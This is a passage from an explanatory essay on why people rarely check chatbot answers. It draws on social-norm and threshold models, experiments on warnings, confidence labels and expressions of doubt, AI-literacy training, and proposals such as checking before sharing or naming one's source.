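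One disclosure included everything that readers wanted, and it appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. The papers didn't share authors, so people had presumably copied it from one another or got it from the same chatbot. In it, the authors say they used AI only to polish their writing and take full responsibility for the content. That may be true of all 95 papers, but the statement would look the same if nobody had checked anything, so readers can't learn much from it. Authors who didn't include this statement may have checked every line without saying so.

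#### A comparison with Wikipedia

Simkute and colleagues liken current research on acceptable AI use to the early days of Wikipedia in education. Wikipedia and chatbots both give students a convenient source that is sometimes wrong. But everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text and can check its references and edit history. A reader who finds a mistake can correct it for later readers. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so checking it normally helps only that person and anyone they tell. Students and teachers can therefore form a shared view of a Wikipedia article more easily than of a chatbot's answers.

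### Why beliefs about other people lag behind

Most people in an office may come to think AI answers should be checked long before they realise that their colleagues agree. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of such delays. The model applies to any group in which a new practice competes with an old one, though it isn't about AI.

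Each person in the office has a view, y, from −1 (checking is a waste of time) to 1 (everyone should check). She also has a belief, z, about the average view of the others, on the same scale. Her action, x, is 1 if she speaks up for checking, −1 if she speaks against it and 0 if she says nothing. In each round, she chooses an action, then adjusts her own view, then her belief about the others.

**Choosing an action.** She picks the action with the highest value of u:

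u = b·x − c·|x| + k₁·y·x + k₂·z·x

Here b is the benefit of the new practice and c is the penalty for speaking up for either side. The last two terms measure how much she wants to act on her own view (k₁) and to agree with what she thinks the others believe (k₂). Saying nothing always scores 0.

Suppose a woman is moderately in favour of checking (y = 0.4) but believes that the others are against it (z = −0.6). With b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and k₁ = k₂ = 0.5, speaking up for checking scores 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2. Speaking against it also scores −0.2, so she says nothing. If she knew that the others shared her view (z = 0.4), speaking up for it would score 0.3, so she would do it. An office full of people like her would stay silent even though they all favour checking.

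**Adjusting her own view.** Let m be the average position of the people who spoke up in that round. Her new view is:

y + α₁·(x − y) + β₁·|m|·(m − y) + γ₁·b

The α₁ term pulls her view towards what she did, so if she keeps quiet, she gradually cares less about checking. The β₁ term pulls it towards what she heard from others, and the γ₁ term towards the practice that benefits her.

**Adjusting her belief about others.** Her new belief is:

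z + α₂·(y − z) + β₂·(m − z) + γ₂·b

The α₂ term reflects the tendency to assume that others resemble oneself, and the β₂ term is what she learns from watching them.

When someone changes her mind, nobody else can tell until she acts on it. Early on, few people have done so, so others have little reason to change their beliefs. Even those who have changed their own minds are slow to assume that anyone else has. The gap between what people think and what they believe others think therefore grows at first, then shrinks as more people change what they do. Gavrilets and colleagues show that this can happen even if everyone is honest and nobody stays silent.

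In simulated groups of 10,000 people, the gap grew larger but closed sooner in "loose" cultures, which tolerate people who break norms, than in "tight" ones, which don't. It eventually disappeared in both if everyone could observe the whole group. When people saw only those they were connected to, it could persist in parts of the group.

How long expectations take to settle depends on how often people can act and observe others. By one estimate, 500 rounds of acting and observing could take 50 to 100 days for recycling but 10 to 40 years for attitudes to abortion. If an office worker learns about once a week whether a colleague checked a chatbot's answer, 500 rounds would take her nearly ten years. Chatbots and people's habits will have changed many times by then, so her beliefs might never catch up.

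#### What the model assumes

The authors chose the model's numbers on theoretical grounds and didn't estimate them from data. They also assume that people can observe what others do on average, which is doubtful for checking chatbots' answers.

If nobody can see anyone check, the β₂ term drops out of the model. Leaving aside the benefit, each person's belief about others then drifts towards her own view, so she would come to assume that they agree with her about checking. Many people would be wrong, but the average belief would match the average view, so the group as a whole would neither overestimate nor underestimate support for checking.

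People come to share an error only if the evidence misleads them all in the same direction. For example, people in an office might hear about AI answers only when somebody has failed to check one. Gavrilets and colleagues deliberately left such one-sided evidence out of their model, although it may well be the most important kind for checking AI answers.

### A hundred people and one question

People can make an invisible practice noticeable by asking about it. Suppose each of the 100 employees in an office will start asking colleagues "did you check that?" once enough others do. The number of others who must already be asking before an employee joins in is that employee's threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed models of this kind in 1978.

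In a hypothetical office of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person asks without any encouragement. That is enough for the second, the two of them are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 ask. Raising the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 would reduce the number who ask from 100 to one, because everyone else would then need at least two others to ask first.

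Real thresholds probably aren't spaced so neatly, but the same thing can happen when people fall into groups:

| Number of people | Each will ask once this many others do |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 30 | 25 |
| 40 | 50 |

Ten people ask from the start, which prompts the next 20 to ask. Those 30 prompt another 30, and the resulting 60 prompt everyone else. If the group of 20 needed 11 others to ask first, instead of 8, the question would never spread beyond the first ten people. The average threshold would rise only from 29.1 to 29.7, a change that would hardly show up in a staff survey. One more person who asks without encouragement would make the question spread again.

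The spread also depends on whether people hear each other ask. If the first ten ask in private messages, and each colleague learns of only half of them, the people in the group of 20 each hear of five people asking, when they need to hear of eight before they ask too. The question then spreads no further than the first ten people, even with the original thresholds.

A group's history also affects where it settles. In the office where the group of 20 needs 11 others, suppose everyone already asks, perhaps because a former manager insisted on it. Each person now has 99 others asking, far more than anyone needs, so they all continue. Even if the ten who needed no encouragement left, the other 90 would go on. Another office with the same people could be stuck at ten people asking. Both outcomes are stable, as they were for the two relatives in the family chat.

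Nobody has measured people's thresholds for asking this question, and treating them as a fixed number is a simplification. A question from a manager may count for more than one from a trainee, and people may need fewer examples when the answer is about medicine than about lunch.

Thresholds may also rise as chatbots improve, because people will see less reason to ask. If every threshold above 0 in the table rose by three, people in an office where everybody already asks would keep asking, perhaps even about recipes that are no longer worth checking. In a new office, only ten people would start asking, even when the answer was about how many tablets somebody's father can take.

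## Ways to encourage checking, and how well they work

Proposals for getting people to check AI answers include changing the chatbot's interface, improving users' skill, and changing what people believe about one another. All of them risk making people doubt every answer a little more, so that they reject right answers along with wrong ones. A useful proposal would make people check or doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

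Most experiments on encouraging checking use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, which makes any measure that increases doubt look more useful than it would be with a real chatbot. A real chatbot is right far more often on most questions, so the same amount of doubt would save people from fewer errors and lead them to reject more right answers.

### Changing the interface

#### Standing notices

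The easiest measure to add is a notice like the one near ChatGPT's text box. In an experiment published in 2026, 508 adults in Germany imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chatbot's answers. Some had first seen a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had been told anything about the data sources, but excluding them from the analysis didn't change the result.

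The chatbot's answers were all correct, so the study couldn't test whether the notice helps people catch errors. The researchers also didn't measure whether it made people look anything up, but a notice that barely affects trust seems unlikely to lead many people to check a second source.

Repetition probably weakens notices further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how people who see the same warning under every answer come to treat it as background text. They may also take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more as a result. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying.

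*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a standing notice with highlighting the words a model was least sure of and with hinting at the answer without stating it. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of recent research, concludes from this experiment that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Measures that slow people down can reduce overall reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad.

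#### Confidence labels

A label on each answer could work better than a standing notice, because the label for a medicine dose can be different from the label for a recipe. Warren and colleagues tested such labels on 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

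Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw icons for its sources, or a sign of high or low confidence in the form of a label, a percentage, a chat bubble, or wording combined with source icons. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. Among participants who saw one of these signs, the average ratings of accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

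| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence label affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither affected it much. A low-confidence label lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so it can help only if the chatbot puts it mainly on wrong answers. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to look up, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low-confidence label would have made them check.

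One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that if the chatbot reported high confidence, she would assume it had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Others took 85% confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source.

Warning labels could still save a lot of effort if wrong answers were more likely to get them. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 out of 1,000 cookery answers wrong and puts a warning on 100 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones. Of the answers with a warning, 30% are wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. For the cook who wanted a buttermilk substitute, checking is worthwhile if more than about 1 answer in 9 is wrong, so she should check the answers with a warning and use the others. If the warnings were placed at random, about 5% of the answers in each group would be wrong, and neither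 group would be worth checking. For the painkiller dose, checking is worthwhile if more than about 1 answer in 6,300 is wrong, so even the answers without a warning would need a check.

#### Answers that admit doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI system that was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For some, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and for others with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could use other sources. The table shows how often people's final answers were right:

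| | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without expressions of doubt | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half of the answers | 40.1% | 88.7% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half of the answers | 47.8% | 90.2% |
| No AI answers | 64.7% | 77.9% |

Having the AI say "I'm not sure" helped people resist wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, so its effect seems to be selective, unlike that of notices. It also seems to have led to more checking. People whose AI sometimes said this reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others, though they didn't click on the AI's links more often. They still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

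Expressions of doubt look less helpful when answers with and without them are compared within each group. Adding "I'm not sure" to an answer raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. For "It's not clear", the gain was about 15 points and the loss about 12. By these figures, "I'm not sure" would increase the number of right final answers only if the chatbot was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. For "It's not clear", the threshold is about 43%.

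These estimates are imprecise, and a wrong medical answer usually does more harm than a rejected right one. Kim and colleagues also placed the phrases expressing doubt at random. A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong would lead people to reject fewer right answers.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and recorded what people looked up. Their 192 participants, all with degrees, answered eight medical questions with an AI system that was again right half the time. A quarter saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

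The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without a display). The diagram made people check less, with links clicked for 32% of the questions and searches run for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without a display. None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

Most of the searches that people skipped when they had the diagram seem to have been unnecessary, so Villavicencio and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that it steered people away from independent checks. People with the diagram searched 34% of the time after a wrong answer, as often as people without a display did overall, but only 16% of the time after a right one. Their accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because searching was little help with such hard questions. One participant reported verifying carefully online and feeling very confident, but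 got half the questions right.

#### Slowing people down, or making checks cheaper

Some designs interrupt people before they can accept an answer. *VArify* (2026) lists several, including delaying the answer, asking users for their own guess first, and asking them to consider the risks. The button that Liao and Sundar made people click is another example. A forced pause gives people time to think but doesn't show them where any mistakes are.

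Making checks easier may work better. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see, next to each claim, the passage the chatbot had relied on, rather than a link to a whole page. If this cut the cost of checking a recipe from $0.50 to $0.10, checking would be worthwhile if at least 1 answer in 45 was wrong, rather than 1 in 9. The chatbot would still choose the passage and might choose one from a page that repeats its mistake.

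Experiments give this approach some support. According to the review of recent research, one study found that an AI's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The paper suggests that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This would at least direct readers to a particular sentence, although many wrong answers contain no contradictions.

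The main objection to all these designs is that chatbot makers, who control the interface, could lose users by adopting them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw "I'm not sure" were less inclined to use the system again. But when Warren and colleagues told participants that an answer was wrong, trust fell further if the answer had carried a high-confidence label. Companies therefore have a reason to label answers honestly where users find out about errors, as with recipes, but much less reason where they may not, as with the father's medicines.

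### Teaching people to judge answers

Lessons about AI would help users with any interface, but short ones can teach the wrong thing. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Those students and a randomly chosen comparison group then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* reports that the text didn't significantly reduce that share and made students ignore more of the right suggestions.

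Telling people to be sceptical had a similar result in a different task. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI system whose advice got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, says that calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

Practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The students learned why chatbots give wrong answers, then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the reply and asking again if it fell short. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 students who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in, and half of these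 questions left out important information.

Students who had attended accepted 52% of the faulty questions, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3.

That gain is modest, and the workshop may not account for all of it. Classes were assigned to the workshop based on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question also isn't checking, and Clerc and colleagues didn't measure whether students consulted anything else. But the workshop seems to have made students more selective. Untrained students gave worse answers when they replaced a good suggested question with their own, while trained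 students could do so without losing marks.

Students' ratings of their own AI knowledge and attitudes in this study didn't reliably predict what they did or how well they scored. Asking people how careful they have become may therefore be a poor way to evaluate lessons.

Learning about AI may make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which more AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance by more than novices did. They might check less because they feel able to spot errors by eye. A lesson could counter this by showing people their own mistakes or giving them error rates for particular kinds of question. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends plain summaries of how well a model can be expected to perform, because a score of 85% on a technical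 test means little to most users. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at recipes but bad at bus times can focus on checking the bus times.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People with access to it got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying for accuracy raised the 9% to 16%, still below the score of people without AI. So not bothering to check explains part of the problem, but not all of it.

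### Telling people what others do

A message such as "most people here check AI answers before sharing them" is supposed to work by changing what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, or beliefs about what others do. It will change someone's behavior only if they had underestimated how many others check and would check if they thought enough others did.

Truthfully telling people that few others check AI answers can backfire in the same way. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, everyone believes that about 50 check. Ten people always check, another 20 check if they think at least 40 others do, and the remaining 70 check only if they think at least 60 others do. So 30 people check. If the manager puts up a poster with the true figure, the group of 20 will stop, leaving only 10 who check. If the manager instead put up a false figure of 70, everyone would check, at least until people asked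 each other whether they do.

No published experiment seems to have tested messages about social norms for checking AI answers. In other fields, the results are mixed. Wadhwa and colleagues cite experiments in India and Colombia in which messages about what most people do often had no effect or backfired when the behavior was uncommon. Messages about what people approve of produced modest improvements.

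A 2026 study of climate action measured both what people said and what they did. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, describes five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the US by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. In the first, researchers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it. They also asked them to guess how others had responded:

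| | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were willing to donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

In two later surveys, the researchers told some people that 68% of participants were willing to contribute and others that 4% had donated, and told a third group nothing. People who heard the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate, while those who heard the 4% figure were no more willing than the third group. Neither message had an obvious effect on actual donations.

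Such messages may still change behaviour. If donations were as rare in the later surveys as in the first, a small change would have been hard to detect. Asking a household to give away 1% of its income is also a much bigger request than asking it to read a leaflet. A Stanford researcher who wasn't involved told Milligan that people may need to hear a message repeatedly or experience the norm for themselves. Checking AI answers is usually private, and she added that private behaviour such as donating may do less to encourage others to act than behaviour they can see.

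Tiede's team also found that people overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones, whatever the subject. If this also applies to AI answers, people will overestimate how many others check them if few do, and underestimate how many think answers should be checked if most think so. Telling people how few others check would then discourage checking, while telling them how many think people should check might encourage it.

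An employer could therefore tell staff that about nine in ten chatbot users accept at least some responsibility for checking, as F-Secure found. That seems better than telling them that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it. The second figure is more alarming, but an employee could easily take it as permission not to check. The climate study suggests, though, that the first figure might change what people say more than what they do. Tiede told the University of Erfurt that the main challenge may be to make the right behaviour easier, not to convince people. For AI answers, that could mean showing the source passage beside the claim.

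### The case against always checking

Even if one of these methods worked very well, using it to spread the rule "always check" might be a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and spends two minutes checking each answer would spend about 120 hours a year on it. If 2% of the answers are wrong and checking catches 90% of the errors, she would catch about 66 errors a year, or one for every two hours or so of checking. That is time well spent if the error is in a medicine dose, but not if it is in a pancake recipe.

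People will see one another break the rule every day and have to guess which breaches matter, even if everyone understands that it isn't meant literally, just as "always tell the truth" allows for birthday surprises. The student who watched classmates ignore a ban on AI concluded that students wouldn't follow it, not that it had sensible exceptions.

People could also follow the rule without checking properly. The 95 conference papers with the same statement of responsibility show how quickly people can adopt the wording, while no one knows whether they did the work. A token check can be worse than none. Suppose the woman's father would normally read the leaflet himself and catch half of the chatbot's errors. Under the new rule, she glances at the first search result, catches 30% of them, and writes "checked" under her message. If he then doesn't read the leaflet, the family catches 30% of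 the errors instead of half.

Chatbot makers might welcome the rule that users should check answers, because a company could then say that a harmed user has only herself to blame. One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment thought the AI expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". But users and companies could both have a duty, and the Munich court refused to excuse Google on the grounds that readers could have checked. A family can expect its members to check without excusing the chatbot's maker. The risk that the rule will be used to shift blame is greater if companies promote it.

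### Narrower rules

Three narrower rules would avoid much of the waste. Nobody seems to have compared them in an experiment, so the argument for each is based on what people would have to do to follow it and whether others could see them doing it.

| Rule | Effort | Can others see whether someone followed it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check when the stakes are high | Small for most people, since few questions qualify | Rarely | Minor errors that reach many people |
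| Check before passing an answer on | Depends on how much a person shares | Only if the sender mentions it | Answers that people act on themselves |
| Say whether you have checked | A few seconds | Yes, but the statement may be false | Errors that neither the sender nor the reader looks for |

The rule of checking when the stakes are high follows most directly from the cost-benefit formula, and few rules would serve an individual better. But it would make a weak social norm, because people disagree about what counts as high stakes and can always decide afterwards that a question seemed minor. The woman presumably wouldn't have forwarded the answer about the medicines so casually if she had thought it was dangerous.

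Checking before passing an answer on has a clearer trigger, since people know when they are about to press "send". It also covers the answers that could hurt someone other than the user, where a norm can help most. More of Warren and colleagues' survey respondents gave sharing as a reason to double-check (52%) than gave high stakes (39%), so the rule would build on something many people say they already do. One check can also benefit many readers. If the woman sent the buttermilk recipe to 30 people who all tried it, a check costing $0.50 would save them about $6.75 in total, though it wouldn't have been worthwhile for her own pancakes alone.

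The rule would still be a nuisance for trivia, since someone who shares a chatbot's list of funny cat names shouldn't have to verify it. It also doesn't protect a man who looks up his own dose and takes it.

Saying whether one has checked an answer takes the least effort of these rules, and it is the only one that makes checking visible to others. If people mentioned their checks, newcomers could pick up the habit, and colleagues could form accurate beliefs about one another's checking. A reader who sees "I haven't checked this" also knows that the answer still needs checking.

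A weakness of this rule is that saying "ChatGPT told me this and I haven't checked it" means admitting both to using AI, which people already hide, and to being careless. Many would say nothing, or claim a check they never made. If people did adopt a standard phrase, it would soon mean as little as the notice under the chatbot's text box.

Naming the source would help with most of these problems. A sender who hasn't opened the leaflet will find it harder to write "The leaflet says not to take them together" than "checked". The wording also changes from one message to the next, so people can't paste it in automatically. A doubtful reader can check the same source, and the sender avoids the embarrassment of mentioning AI because she is passing on information from the leaflet.

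People could combine the rules by naming a source when they pass on an answer that might hurt someone, and otherwise saying that they haven't checked or adding nothing. The woman at work, who had no leaflet to hand, would have had to add one line to her message: "This is from ChatGPT, so please read the leaflet before you take them."
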